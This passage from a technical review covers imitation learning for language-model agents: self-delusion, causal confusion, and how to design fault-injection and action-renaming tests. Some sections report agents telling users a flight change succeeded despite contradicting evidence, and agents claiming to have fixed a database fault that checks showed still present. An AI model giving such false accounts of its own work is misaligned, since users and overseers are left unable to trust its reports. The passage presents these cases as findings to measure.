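A student that conditions on its own pull of arm 3 multiplies the odds that arm 3 is the best, relative to any other arm, by $0.6/0.1 = 6$. Seeing no payout multiplies them by $0.25/0.75 = 1/3$. Together these updates double the odds, so the probability rises from 20% to 33% after a failure. If the student treats the pull as an intervention, it updates only on the lack of a payout, and the probability falls to about 8%.

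Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of twenty pulls with each method. With conditioning, one run settled on the best arm, but in the other two most pulls went to a wrong arm. With intervention, by the end, most pulls went to the best arm in all three runs.

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) extended a similar game to 2,000 steps. In some settings, the student that conditioned on its own actions repeated its first arm indefinitely and was right in only one run out of five. The student that treated its actions as interventions matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. The conditioning student succeeded in more settings when the expert was less reliable, as the odds calculation suggests, because each action by an expert who often errs is weaker evidence and the payouts can outweigh it.

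The same group trained students to control simulated running robots whose target speed only the expert knew. Giving a behaviour-cloned student its last five steps made it perform worse. A student trained online with DAgger did not show this sharp decline. Language-model agents always read their earlier actions, and self-delusion may be one reason they sometimes repeat failed ones.

### When the error does not arise, and how to train it away

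Conditioning and intervening give the same predictions if no hidden common cause links the expert's actions to what happens next. For example, a model that can see where the prize is learns nothing about its location from its own choice. The predictions are also nearly the same if the observations reveal the hidden cause, and Ortega and colleagues expect self-delusion to matter little in such domains. A coding agent that can read the whole repository and run the tests is often in this position. The problem remains for an agent that learned to search closed drawers from an expert with a map, because it can mistake its own choice of drawer for evidence of what the drawer contains.

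For the other cases, Ortega and colleagues propose counterfactual teaching. During training, the student chooses an action, which goes into the record. The expert, which knows the hidden fact, then names the action it would have taken. The training loss depends on the probability the student gave that action. In a game with two attempts, the student might open box 1 and find a frog, and the expert would then name box 2.

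This closely resembles DAgger, but the reason for it is different. DAgger helps less as the student gets better at predicting the expert. A hidden common cause, however, keeps ordinary imitation biased no matter how capable the student is or how many recordings it has.

Recordings can't provide this kind of teaching. If the student opens box 1 but the recorded expert opened box 2, the recording doesn't show what the student would have found. Switching to a recording that begins with box 1 doesn't help, because the prize is in box 1 in all of those recordings. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

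Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, reduced the error without an expert by training a model on its own attempts. Their game was a padlock with 15 switches. The last five digits of the code changed from game to game, and only the expert knew them. After imitation, the model wrongly expected its own settings to open the lock. Further training on its own runs, labelled with whether the lock had opened, reduced their measure of this error from 1.39 to 0.18. But the success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, because the model had learned that its guesses could be wrong but had not learned to search for the code much better.

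It is less clear how much of this applies to current language-model agents. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that fine-tuned models are more certain about the next token when reading their own text than when reading another model's. The base model they tested showed no such difference. A model that can recognise its own actions could, in principle, stop treating them as an expert's. But self-delusion would also make a model more certain, so the finding doesn't settle whether models make this correction.

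### Causal confusion

A student can also rely on the wrong part of a record even when the expert had no hidden knowledge. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Because braking lasts for a while, the light predicts most of the recorded braking. A student that brakes only when the light is on does well on the recordings, including held-out ones. On the road, the light stays off until the student brakes, so the student never brakes. It has mistaken something that accompanies the expert's action for its cause, an error called causal confusion.

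To test for it, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input in several control tasks and video games. In Pong, the student that saw the previous action predicted held-out expert moves better than the student that didn't, but scored worse when it played. They also cite an earlier experiment with a simulated car, in which a student that saw the car's past path predicted held-out driving better but drove only about half as far between failures or other stopping points.

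The recorded distance was 145 for the student with the past path and 269 for the student without it. The student with the path also had about twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied widely.

A similar problem can arise in the mug task. If every recorded `take` succeeded, a student can decide when to go to the microwave by checking for its own `take` command instead of the environment's reply. Both cues predict the recorded actions equally well, since they differ only when `take` fails. When it does fail, a student that relies on the command goes to the microwave without the mug. A tester can expose this reliance by changing the reply but not the command.

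de Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs, then try different subsets in the environment and keep the one that earns the most reward. In two simple control tasks, this took tens of runs. It works best when the inputs divide neatly into separate features, which the text of an agent's record does not obviously do.

Spencer and colleagues dispute the causal diagnosis. They point out that the students in these experiments could observe every relevant variable, so there was no hidden common cause. They attribute the failures to covariate shift, made worse by limited data or an inadequate model, and argue that behaviour cloning would succeed with unlimited data covering every situation. They accept that it would fail even with such data if a common cause were truly hidden. The choice of remedy therefore depends on whether a cause is hidden.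 Recordings of failed `take` commands should help the student that ignores replies, but no number of recordings from the informed expert would help the student with the two boxes.

The dispute has ended, but the practical problem remains. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a family of such failures in driving and robotics. It notes that the only fix shown to carry over from one failure to another is querying the expert during training, which is resource-intensive.

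### Learning to experiment from recordings

Some recordings show an expert finding things out. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested whether a student could learn to do the same by behaviour cloning alone.

The main environment had five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed in every run. The expert first set each variable in turn and observed the results. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best action. D did not affect E, even indirectly, in any of the 1,277 causal structures used in training. In the test runs, D strongly influenced E, and in the hardest condition, setting D was the best way to raise E.

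The student earned close to the highest possible reward in these tests. Its choices matched the best action more often than they matched the choices of any of four simpler rules, such as repeating the action that had produced the highest value or relying on correlations. It had worked out a causal link that was absent from its training and used it.

The student performed much worse when the researchers removed the experimenting phase or let it only watch the variables change. Variety in training also mattered. The student generalised less well with 428 structures and did poorly with 195.

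These results are compatible with self-delusion because the expert began without knowing the causal links. Its first actions therefore carried no hidden information about them, and its later choices depended on results that the student could also see. The box game also works if the expert does not know where the prize is. Suppose it opens a box at random and, on finding a frog, opens the other one. Seeing this expert open box 1 leaves the probability of a prize there at 1/2, the same as when the student chooses it. Half the recordings now show a frog followed by the right response, but a developer who kept only the shortest successful runs would discard that half.

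Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, without fine-tuning it. The model read four example games and then had to find out whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward in a new game. One of the three was never the answer in the examples. The model could handle games where that feature was the answer if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. It did noticeably worse when the expert in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it found the answer. Performance dropped drastically when the omitted feature was texture, because the expert always tried texture last and so never tried it in these examples.

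The environments were small, and Lampinen and colleagues do not suggest that passive training is as good as acting during training. *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction* (Butkus and Kriegeskorte, 2025) later supported part of their result. In that study, a model trained to predict text about causal systems could answer questions about what would have happened otherwise, even for systems where its training text had described only interventions. However, getting a model to answer such questions is easier than getting it to act on the answers over many turns.

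Being able to experiment also doesn't guarantee that an agent will experiment well. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models a machine and four objects, two of which could switch it on. The models chose their own tests to find out which two objects worked and whether the machine needed both or just one of them. When either was enough, GPT-5 solved all 24 games and deepseek-chat solved 11. When the machine needed both, GPT-5 solved 22 and deepseek-chat solved one. Stronger models have appeared since, but a tester still can't assume that an agent will investigate a surprising reply in a useful way.

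## Setting up a test that uses interventions

To measure the effect of an intervention, a tester compares runs that include it with runs that don't. The tester states the claim to be tested, chooses what to change and when, confirms that the task still has a solution, sets up a control condition, repeats the runs and scores them.

### Stating the claim

Comparing an agent's success rates with and without moving a mug is enough to show whether it fails more often after the move. Showing that the agent ignores signs of the move also requires proof that it had read such a sign before it acted on the old location.

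He, Dong and colleagues (2026) worked out in *SSCBench* what the second kind of claim requires. In one of their airline tasks, a user asks the agent to change a reservation. The test blocks the update, but the tool still replies `status: success`. The agent can find this out by reading the reservation again. In one run, it tells the user that the flight has changed and reads the unchanged reservation only afterwards. In another, it reads the unchanged reservation first and then makes the same false statement, so the agent ignored a contradiction only in this second run.

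He and colleagues locate two events in each run. $T_E$ is the step by which the record contains enough evidence to refute the false reply. $T_S$ is the first step at which the agent uses the fact in question, rightly or wrongly. To say that the agent ignored a contradiction, a tester needs $T_E < T_S$. The evidence must come from a source at least as authoritative as the false reply, concern the same reservation and request, and be independent of the intervention. It must also contradict the reply without relying on facts that only the evaluator knows.

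The study has 1,191 runs with a fault, across four kinds of fault and five models. The main analysis of the blocked airline update covers 141 of them. In 101 of these, the agent adopted the fault, meaning it relied on the false success message. In just 17 of those 101 runs, the unchanged reservation appeared in the record before the agent first used the false fact. In 27 it appeared afterwards, and in the other 57 it never appeared.

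The evidence arrived in time in 57 of the 141 runs, and the agent still adopted the fault in 17 of those, or 30%. It adopted the fault in all 84 runs where the evidence came late or never. The overall adoption rate of 72% therefore correctly measures how far the false message spread, but it is more than double the rate at which agents ignored a contradiction. The models also differed greatly in whether they checked for evidence. GPT-5.6 Luna had it in time in all 29 of its runs, while deepseek-v4-pro never saw it in any of its 30. Failing to check is a weakness too, but it needs a different remedy from ignoring what a check shows.

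### Choosing what to change, and when

A change can be temporary or permanent. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), a retry clears a temporary fault, such as a timeout, with probability 0.5, but never clears a permanent one, such as a denied permission. Including both kinds tests whether the agent tries again when a retry could work and finds another route when it can't.

A tester also has to choose between one kind of change and a realistic mixture. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) matched their mixture to failures that developers had reported in public software projects, and 91% of the faults in it were permanent (*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*). They treat the mixture as a stress test because people are more likely to report faults that persist. A mixture gives a better estimate of how much trouble an agent will have in use, but a single change makes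 it much easier to identify what the agent mishandled.

The timing of a change determines which state the agent is in when it occurs. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, set each fault to fire on the first suitable call at or after a step number equal to half the number of user turns. The median fault fired at step 3, although the reference solutions had a median of seven calls. Faults tied to a particular tool could fire only once the agent called that tool, and they fired at a median of step 5, compared with step 2 for the others. Differences in the effects of these faults could therefore be partly due to timing. Tying the change to an event, such as the agent reading that the mug is on the table, makes the states more comparable.

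Another option is to give every step the same chance of a fault, as *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) does. Longer tasks then get more faults on average. With a 10% chance at each step, a five-step task has a 41% chance of at least one fault, and a twenty-step task has an 88% chance. If success falls with task length in such a test, the extra faults may be the reason.

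Text edited for an intervention should show no signs of the edit. *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of models that simulate environments, shows a judge two nearly identical actions and asks it to identify the one the evaluator planted from surface cues alone, such as odd formatting. If the judge guesses correctly and with confidence, the item fails. The same check would suit a falsified tool reply or an altered line in an agent's record.

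### Checking that the task still has a solution

Moving the mug into a closed drawer leaves the task solvable, but locking the drawer may make it impossible. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, ran coding agents under security restrictions, such as a mostly read-only file system. They first replayed the reference solution of each of 89 tasks under the strictest restrictions, and 50 still passed. For another 32, they wrote new solutions that complied with the restrictions. The remaining seven tasks required something the restrictions forbade, so failing them isn't evidence of an agent's lack of skill.

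Discarding every task whose original solution no longer worked would have removed the 32 tasks in which an agent has to depart from the usual route. Those are probably the most useful tasks for testing an agent trained on demonstrations of that route.

The reference solution must not depend on hidden knowledge. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) recommends a solution that investigates the problem as an agent would, because one that jumps to the answer may rely on facts missing from the instructions. To show that the mug task is fair, a script should therefore search the drawers in order and finish within the step limit, rather than go straight to the third drawer.

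The intervention can also break the program that grades the result. On one of Davidovich and colleagues' tasks, the original grader rejected all 36 attempts made under the strictest restrictions. After they relaxed a check that required an incidental detail, 80.6% of the attempts passed.

### Fixing the control condition

The control runs should have the same tasks, prompts, tools and step limits as the other runs, because even small cues can affect the results. When He and colleagues removed a cue to reread the reservation, the number of runs with timely evidence fell from 54 of 115 to none.

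If the intervention needs extra software between the agent and its tools, that software could itself change the results. Iannillo and colleagues therefore used three conditions: no extra software, the software passing everything through unchanged, and the software injecting faults. The first two showed no detectable difference, which supports attributing the drop in the third to the faults. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) tests whether a helpful hint rescues an agent, and it includes a placebo message because any message might make an agent reconsider.

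Some testers apply the intervention only to tasks that the agent has solved without it. He and colleagues do this for each model. This filter removes tasks that are beyond the agent, but one success may be luck. A task that the agent solves half the time will sometimes qualify, and the agent will then fail about half of its later runs on that task even without the intervention. The control should therefore use new runs, not the ones used to select tasks.

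### Repeating the runs

Kraishan ran six models on 24 tasks and counted a run as recovered if it ended in the same state as a fault-free run of the same model on the same task. Runs with a timeout matched a fault-free run 59.6% of the time, while two fault-free runs matched each other 63.3% of the time. The difference of 3.7 percentage points is within ordinary variation between runs. Without the fault-free baseline, the timeout would appear to have prevented recovery in 40.4% of runs. The baseline ranged from 41.7% for three of the models to 84.4% for the most consistent one, so each model needs its own baseline.

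Lowering the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable token, does not remove this variation. Gurram (2026) found in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* that two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero received different marks on about 15% of tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on software tasks for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* and found that the success rate from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run they used.

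The number of repeats needed depends on the size of the effect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues in which detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs on each of 500 tasks, and detecting a one-point gain takes about 36. Intervention tests usually look for larger effects on fewer tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 60% to 50% at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs nearly 400 independent runs per condition, or about 16 on each of 24 tasks. Repeats of one task tend to have similar results, so 16 runs on each of 24 tasks give less information about new tasks than single runs on 400 tasks would.

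Pairing runs of the same task makes better use of them. Gurram replaced one argument in an agent's first tool call with a wrong but well-formed value and compared each run with an untouched run of the same model on the same task. Of 1,085 pairs, 286 were wrong only with the replacement and 47 were wrong only without it. The effect on the error rate is

$$\frac{286-47}{1085} \approx 22.0 \text{ percentage points}.$$

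The 47 pairs show that runs also fail when the tester does not intervene. McNemar's test, the standard significance test for such data, uses only the 333 pairs in which the two results differ. A large study can therefore be uninformative if few pairs differ. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) recommends calculating the required number of differing pairs in advance. Its diagnostic set had 60 errors that a correction could fix, but detecting a five-point effect required 157 differing pairs.

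### Runs that the intervention never reached

An intervention that alters a tool has no effect if the agent never calls that tool. In Kraishan's study, the two faults tied to particular tools fired in 71% and 74% of their trials. Kraishan excluded all 226 trials in which a planned fault had not fired. In the remaining trials, the agent chose the affected tool. These trials may be easier or harder than average, so comparing them with all the fault-free runs may be unfair.

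In their main analysis, which included every run, Iannillo and colleagues found that faults lowered the average task score by 60%. No fault fired in 55 of the 450 runs, and excluding those raised the drop to 67%. In 17 of the 55, the agent gave a plausible answer without calling any tool. Gurram reports an extreme case in which Gemini-2.0-Flash executed no tool in 165 of 175 runs with a planned replacement. Its error rate rose by only 0.6 points, but this doesn't show robustness, because the model was already wrong about 95% of the time.

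The safest approach is to report the result for all planned runs, the share that the intervention reached, and an estimate of the effect on that share. If the agent can't detect the intervention before it fires, a run that it never reaches is simply another control run. On average, then,

$$\text{drop over all runs} = \text{share reached} \times \text{drop in the runs reached}.$$

Dividing the overall drop in success by the share of runs an intervention reached gives the drop in those runs. For example, if an intervention reaches 71% of runs and overall success falls by 20 points, the drop in the runs it reached is about 28 points. The same calculation with Iannillo and colleagues' figures gives a drop of about 68%, close to the 67% they found by exclusion. The formula does not apply to a change that is visible from the start, such as a new command list.

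A tester can also mark the point in each control run where the intervention would have occurred, and compare only runs that reach that point. *Beyond End-to-End Success* counts a pair of runs only if both reach it.

Crashes of the test system need separate treatment. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) reruns crashed episodes once with the same seed, but the denominator still includes every episode that ended because of something the model did, such as replying without a tool call. If some outcomes remain unknown, a tester can calculate the result with the most and least favourable values for them. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) did this when testing whether advice helps agents recover from tool faults. For GPT-4.1, an apparent gain of 1.06 points could have been anything from a loss of 4.63 to a gain of 11.11.

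### What to do after an invalid action

The test also needs a rule for actions that the environment rejects. *LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues, 2025), an early test of imitation from demonstrations in the prompt, used two such rules. It gave 2024 models such as GPT-4o and o1 up to 512 expert runs of simple games. In most games, the program replaced an illegal action with a random legal one and continued the run, but in crosswords it ended the run.

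Ending the run at the first error is simple and avoids rewarding luck. But a single formatting error then prevents the agent from attempting the remaining steps, and the tester can't see whether it would have repeated the error or recovered.

Replacing a rejected action with a random one keeps the run going, but from a state that the agent did not choose. The record also shows a correctly written action in place of the rejected one, and Ruoss and colleagues note that a model can learn the right format from it. A test of unfamiliar command names would therefore teach the agent those names. Random actions can also earn points. In the Atari game Phoenix, random play outscored every model. In one version of a grid-world task, almost all of o1-preview's actions were illegal once it had two or more demonstrations, so its score largely measured random movement. Ruoss and colleagues report the share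 of illegal actions separately, so readers can identify such cases.

More recent tests often let the agent see its error. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) returns the reason for the error and the correct form, counts the attempt as a turn, and ends the run after two errors in a row. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) allows one correction without advancing the environment. *M3-BENCH* (2026) is stricter and gives the whole episode a score of zero.

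| Rule after an invalid action | Effect on later states | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| End the run | There are none | Hides repetition and recovery |
| Substitute a random legal action | They depend partly on chance, and the record shows a legal action | Teaches the format and can add or remove reward |
| Return the error and charge a turn | They follow from the agent's own choices, and the record shows the error | A detailed error message can make recovery easy |
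| Return the error and allow a free correction | The environment waits, but the record shows the error | Understates the cost of the error |

When an agent trained on demonstrations issues an invalid command, it is usually best to return the environment's ordinary error and count the attempt as a turn. Demonstrations often lack the state that follows a rejected command, and this rule lets the tester observe the agent in that state. A limit of two invalid actions in a row would be too low to measure repetition.

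### Defining the scores

All of the following scores should start from the first reply that the intervention affects, and in control runs from the corresponding point.

- The rate of invalid actions is the number of rejected actions divided by the number of all actions. *Sentry* (2026) includes malformed calls, missing arguments, unavailable tools and invalid targets. It helps to count format errors and invalid targets separately, because a missing mug causes only the latter.
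- The rate of repeated invalid actions is the share of rejected actions that the agent immediately issues again in identical form.
- The rate of inappropriate actions is the share of accepted actions that are wrong for the current state.
- The recovery rate is the share of runs that reach the goal after the intervention.
- Extra steps are the number of steps in a run minus the average for control runs of the same task.

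Small differences in how repetition is defined can change the results greatly. In Kraishan's study, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row after a fault in 12.5% to 22.2% of trials, depending on the fault, but did so with identical arguments in only 0.8% to 1.8%. Opening three drawers in turn would count as repetition under the first definition, although it is a sensible way to look for a mug.

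*MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) offers a three-level scale for judging inappropriate actions, applied to the step after an action that had no effect. An agent scores 2 if it recognises the failure in its reasoning and adapts, 1 if it adapts without mentioning the failure, and 0 if it carries on as though the action had worked.

Recovery can mean several things. Kraishan defines it as a match with the model's own fault-free run. This avoids blaming the fault for tasks the model could never do, but it also counts a run as recovered if it fails in the same way as the fault-free run. Comparing how often each condition reaches the goal avoids this problem. He and colleagues distinguish between preventing an error, withdrawing it later, and repairing its effects. In 26 of the 27 airline runs where the evidence came late, the agent no longer maintained the false claim at the end, but this doesn't show that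 it had undone anything it did in the meantime.

The number of extra steps a fault causes is hard to measure when runs hit the step limit. In Kraishan's study, 27% of trials ended at the limit of 15 tool calls. How many more calls those trials would have used is unknown, so the average probably understates the number of extra steps.

The tester should judge success by the final state of the environment, since an agent's report may be wrong. In a stress test in *Incident-Arena* (2026), an outside process reintroduced a database fault about once a second. The agent reported that it had fixed the fault in 11 of 17 runs, but all 11 failed checks of the database. The tester also has to decide in advance whether the agent must follow a set procedure. In Gupta's main study, 318 of 1,879 runs reached the correct state but failed the full requirements, mostly because the agent had skipped required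 reads and the final report was invalid.

The scoring program also needs to be tested. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) suggests giving it runs whose correct score is known. For example, the program should fail a run that accomplishes nothing and a run that states the required results without making the required changes.

### How far to trust a model as judge

Whether an agent noticed a problem is usually a question about its text, and testers often have another language model answer it. Agreement with human labels is the usual check, but raw agreement can mislead when one answer is much more common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

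$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In 85.9% of trials, Kraishan's judge agreed with a human about whether the agent had treated a result as a problem, for a kappa of 0.69. When the judge also had to distinguish acknowledging a problem from explaining it away, kappa fell to 0.47, and Kraishan based no conclusions on those labels.

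In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a judge agreed with humans on 92.2% of 245 runs about whether the agent had noticed an inherited error (kappa 0.77). The automatic scorer in *ToolRobustBench* (2026) reached 0.78 for task success and 0.76 for the main error. Judges do better with specific criteria. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), a judge given a list of subgoals for each task reached 0.84 to 0.92.

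A judge without the correct answer can miss most of an effect. On the 1,085 pairs for which Gurram's rule-based checker found a 22.0-point rise in errors, a panel of three model judges found a rise of only 2.5 points. The judges saw a description of each task but not the values that the tools should have returned. Across 17 combinations of judge and prompt, agreement with human labels (kappa) ranged from 0.21 to 0.72. The human labelers worked from the same descriptions. Gurram examined 18 cases in which the humans disagreed with the checker, and the tool data supported the checker in 16 and the humans in none.

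Suppose a judge correctly flags a share $s$ of failures and wrongly flags a share $f$ of successes. If these shares are the same in both conditions,

$$\text{measured difference} = (s - f) \times \text{true difference}.$$

If a judge correctly flags a share $s = 0.9$ of failures and wrongly flags a share $f = 0.2$ of successes, a true rise in failures of 20 points appears as 14. If these shares differ between conditions, the judge can show an effect that doesn't exist. He et al. tested a judge that had been told what kind of fault to look for. It judged 20 faulted runs in which the agent had not relied on the fault, and wrongly reported reliance in 16 of them. It made this mistake in only 5 of the 32 runs it judged that had no fault. The judge seems to have reacted to the presence of the fault rather than to what the agent did with it.

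Another method they tested caught about 90% of the runs in which an agent adopted a fault and later saw the contradiction, but only 9% of those in which the contradiction never appeared. The overall figure of 82% does not show this gap. A tester should therefore hand-label a sample from every condition, without knowing which condition each run came from, and calculate the judge's error rates for each condition separately.

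## Changing the names and formats of actions

Suppose an evaluator renames `take` to `grab` in a household environment, lists the new name with the old description, and changes nothing else. An agent that picks commands by reading the list should do about as well as before, but one that has learned to type `take` whenever it needs to pick up an object will do worse.

These two agents can have the same training loss if every demonstration uses the same command names. Renaming the commands reveals the difference between them and barely changes the task, so it is one of the cleanest ways to look for habits learned from demonstrations.

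### The PIPE test

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, built such a test, called PIPE (Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation), for 16 environments from the AgentBench and AgentGym collections. A program between the agent and the environment replaces the command names in the prompt and in the environment's replies. It translates the agent's commands back to the original names, so the environment runs as usual. It rejects commands that use the old names.

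Each environment has two sets of new action names. One uses synonyms, such as `grab` for `take` and `unseal` for `open`, and several reviewers checked that these mean the same as the originals. The other uses the symbols `z1`, `z2` and so on, which an agent can understand only from the descriptions.

Scores fell most in AgentBench's version of WebShop, a simulated online shop with the commands `search` and `click`. AgentLM-14B, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on demonstrations from AgentBench, scored 61.2 with the original names, 4.44 when the commands were `query` and `select`, and 3.08 when they were symbols. The untuned GPT-3.5 scored 46, 56.4 and 50.5 in the same three conditions, so the renamed shop was still usable.

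Replacing action names with symbols can also sharply lower the score of an agent that was not fine-tuned on these demonstrations. In the same shop, GPT-5-mini scored 36.2 with the original names, 34.2 with synonyms, and 1.25 with symbols. To attribute a drop to the demonstrations, a tester therefore needs the same model's score before fine-tuning. The AgentBench results don't include that score because they compare AgentLM with unrelated models from OpenAI.

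### Comparing the changes

The AgentGym results do include that comparison. Gu and colleagues tested four open models before and after fine-tuning them on AgentGym's demonstrations. On ALFWorld, the untuned Qwen3-8B solved 46% of tasks with the original names, 47% with synonyms and 52% with symbols. After fine-tuning, it solved 51%, 36.5% and 37.5%. The average changes are

$$\text{untuned: } \frac{47+52}{2}-46 = +3.5, \qquad \text{tuned: } \frac{36.5+37.5}{2}-51 = -14.$$

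The tuned agent's change is 17.5 points worse than the untuned agent's. With 200 tasks per score and independent runs, the standard error of this difference is about 6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, although a second training run might give a different figure. Fine-tuning raised the agent's score by 5 points with the original names and lowered it by an average of 12.5 points with new ones.

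The same calculation gives very different results in other environments:

| Environment (number of commands) | Untuned Qwen3-8B: original, synonyms, symbols | Change | Tuned Qwen3-8B: original, synonyms, symbols | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (13) | 46, 47, 52 | +3.5 | 51, 36.5, 37.5 | −14.0 |
| SciWorld (26) | 60.1, 55.3, 50.8 | −7.0 | 86.2, 67.1, 59.5 | −22.9 |
| BabyAI (8) | 46.8, 58.2, 71.1 | +17.8 | 79.9, 79.6, 84.2 | +2.0 |
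| WebShop (2) | 10.8, 13.3, 14.6 | +3.2 | 86.4, 80.4, 84.7 | −3.8 |
| TextCraft (3) | 70, 60, 63 | −8.5 | 72, 61, 74 | −4.5 |
| SQLGym (1) | 14.5, 11.5, 2.5 | −7.5 | 12, 12.5, 8.5 | −1.5 |

In SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory, the tuned agent scored much lower under the new names but still did about 10 points better than the untuned one, so some of what it learned did not depend on names. In BabyAI, a grid world, the difference between the two agents' changes in score was 15.8 points, the same as in SciWorld, but the tuned agent lost nothing and the untuned agent improved. A tester should therefore report each agent's change in score as well as the difference between them.

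Low starting scores can also hide an effect. The untuned Gemma3-4B solved only 7.5% of ALFWorld tasks, so its score could fall by at most 7.5 points, whereas the tuned version's score fell from 30.5% to 10.5% and 4.5%.

### Where fine-tuned agents held up

Tuned agents handled new action names well in SQLGym, where the agent writes one database query, and fairly well in TextCraft, a crafting game. In AgentGym's WebShop, three of the four tuned models lost only 4 to 9 points, but Gemma3-4B lost 23.

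Gu and colleagues suggest that agents learn what commands mean when they have few commands and plenty of demonstrations, but that memorising the names is easier when they have many commands and less data. They recommend breaking complex demonstrations into simpler ones that each focus on one tool. The number of commands fits the AgentGym results, since the two environments with the most severe losses, ALFWorld and SciWorld, have 13 and 26 commands.

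This explanation fits AgentBench less well. AgentLM's score collapsed in AgentBench's version of WebShop, which has two commands and 351 demonstrations, but fell only 5 to 9 points in the knowledge-graph environment, which has seven commands and 324 demonstrations. In the database environment, which also has two commands, the scores of the 7B and 14B versions of AgentLM did not fall, but the 70B version's score fell from 42 to 2 with synonyms and to 13.3 with symbols. All three sizes had the same demonstrations and renaming, so the environment alone cannot explain which models fail.

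AgentGym supplied 3,930 WebShop demonstrations, about eleven times as many as AgentBench, and the models trained on them were newer. Either difference could explain why those agents coped with the changed actions, and nobody has varied the two separately.

Whether longer training helps depends on the environment. Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes through AgentBench demonstrations and tested it after each pass. In the database environment, the score with the original names rose early while the scores with new names fell, and the gap narrowed later. In SciWorld, the gap never closed during a similar run on AgentGym's demonstrations. A developer who chooses a checkpoint by its score with the original names may therefore choose one that depends heavily on those names.

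### Old commands after the change

In some failed runs, the agent keeps using an invalid command after an error message gives the valid one. In one WebShop run, where the valid commands are `find` and `press`, the agent issues `click[delft]`. The environment replies that `click` is invalid and that the agent should use `press`, but the agent's next command is `click[xx-large]`. In an ALFWorld run, the agent tries `go to desk 1`, is told to use `navigate to`, and then tries `go to drawer 1`.

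These replies are much more helpful than ALFWorld's usual "Nothing happens" because they contain the correct command, so the agent can recover without search or inference. Having the rejected command in its record may make the agent more likely to try it again. A tester can check this by editing the record.

Gu and colleagues counted how often agents used old names after each renaming. The averages per task were:

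| Agent | ALFWorld: synonyms, symbols | SciWorld: synonyms, symbols | WebShop: synonyms, symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned Gemma3-4B | 5.51, 2.08 | 13.22, 14.27 | 4.02, 0.09 |
| Tuned Gemma3-12B | 1.76, 1.23 | 8.27, 11.37 | 1.45, 0.01 |
| Tuned Qwen3-8B | 0.83, 0.39 | 3.69, 6.70 | 0.04, 0.00 |
| Tuned Qwen3-14B | 0.29, 0.28 | 3.90, 5.31 | 0.39, 0.01 |

Before fine-tuning, the same four models almost never used old names in these environments. Their highest average was 0.43, for Gemma3-4B in WebShop with synonyms.

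Database queries were an exception. With synonyms, the untuned Gemma3-4B used the old format 6.91 times per task, and fine-tuning reduced this to 0.41. The old format is the standard marker that opens a block of SQL code, which any model will have seen many times in pretraining. Using an old name is therefore evidence of a habit, but the model may have learned that habit in pretraining rather than from the demonstrations.

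An average of less than one old command per task can explain a fall in success if a few stuck runs produce most of the commands. With synonyms, the tuned Qwen3-8B issued about 166 old commands over 200 ALFWorld tasks and solved 29 fewer tasks. If all the old commands came from the 29 tasks, those tasks would average almost six commands each. To check this, a tester should report the share of failed runs that contain an old command, as well as the average.

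### When both names work

Gu and colleagues also measured which name an agent prefers when it can use either. The prompt lists the old name and the synonym as equivalent, and the environment accepts both. Their measure, Interface Reliance, is

$$\mathrm{IR} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{n_{\text{old}}^{(k)}+\alpha}{n_{\text{new}}^{(k)}+\alpha}\right).$$

Here $K$ is the number of tasks, and $n_{\text{old}}^{(k)}$ and $n_{\text{new}}^{(k)}$ are how many times the agent uses old and new names in task $k$. The constant $\alpha$, usually 1, prevents division by zero. A score of 1 means no overall preference, and 3 means roughly three uses of old names for each use of new ones. Every task runs twice, once with each set of names listed first, because agents may favour whatever comes first.

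The logarithms stop a few long runs from dominating the average. Suppose an agent uses a new name once in one task and old names 20 times in another. With $\alpha = 1$, the two ratios are 0.5 and 21. Their ordinary average is 10.75, but the formula gives about 3.2.

In SciWorld, the four models scored between 0.22 and 0.88 before fine-tuning and between 2.65 and 7.69 afterwards. In AgentGym's ALFWorld, their scores went from about 1 to between 1.13 and 4.37. AgentLM-13B had the highest score, 15.5, in AgentBench's ALFWorld, but the renaming there changes only the labels that introduce the agent's thoughts and actions. The score therefore shows that the model relies heavily on the word `ACTION`, not that it relies on commands such as `take`.

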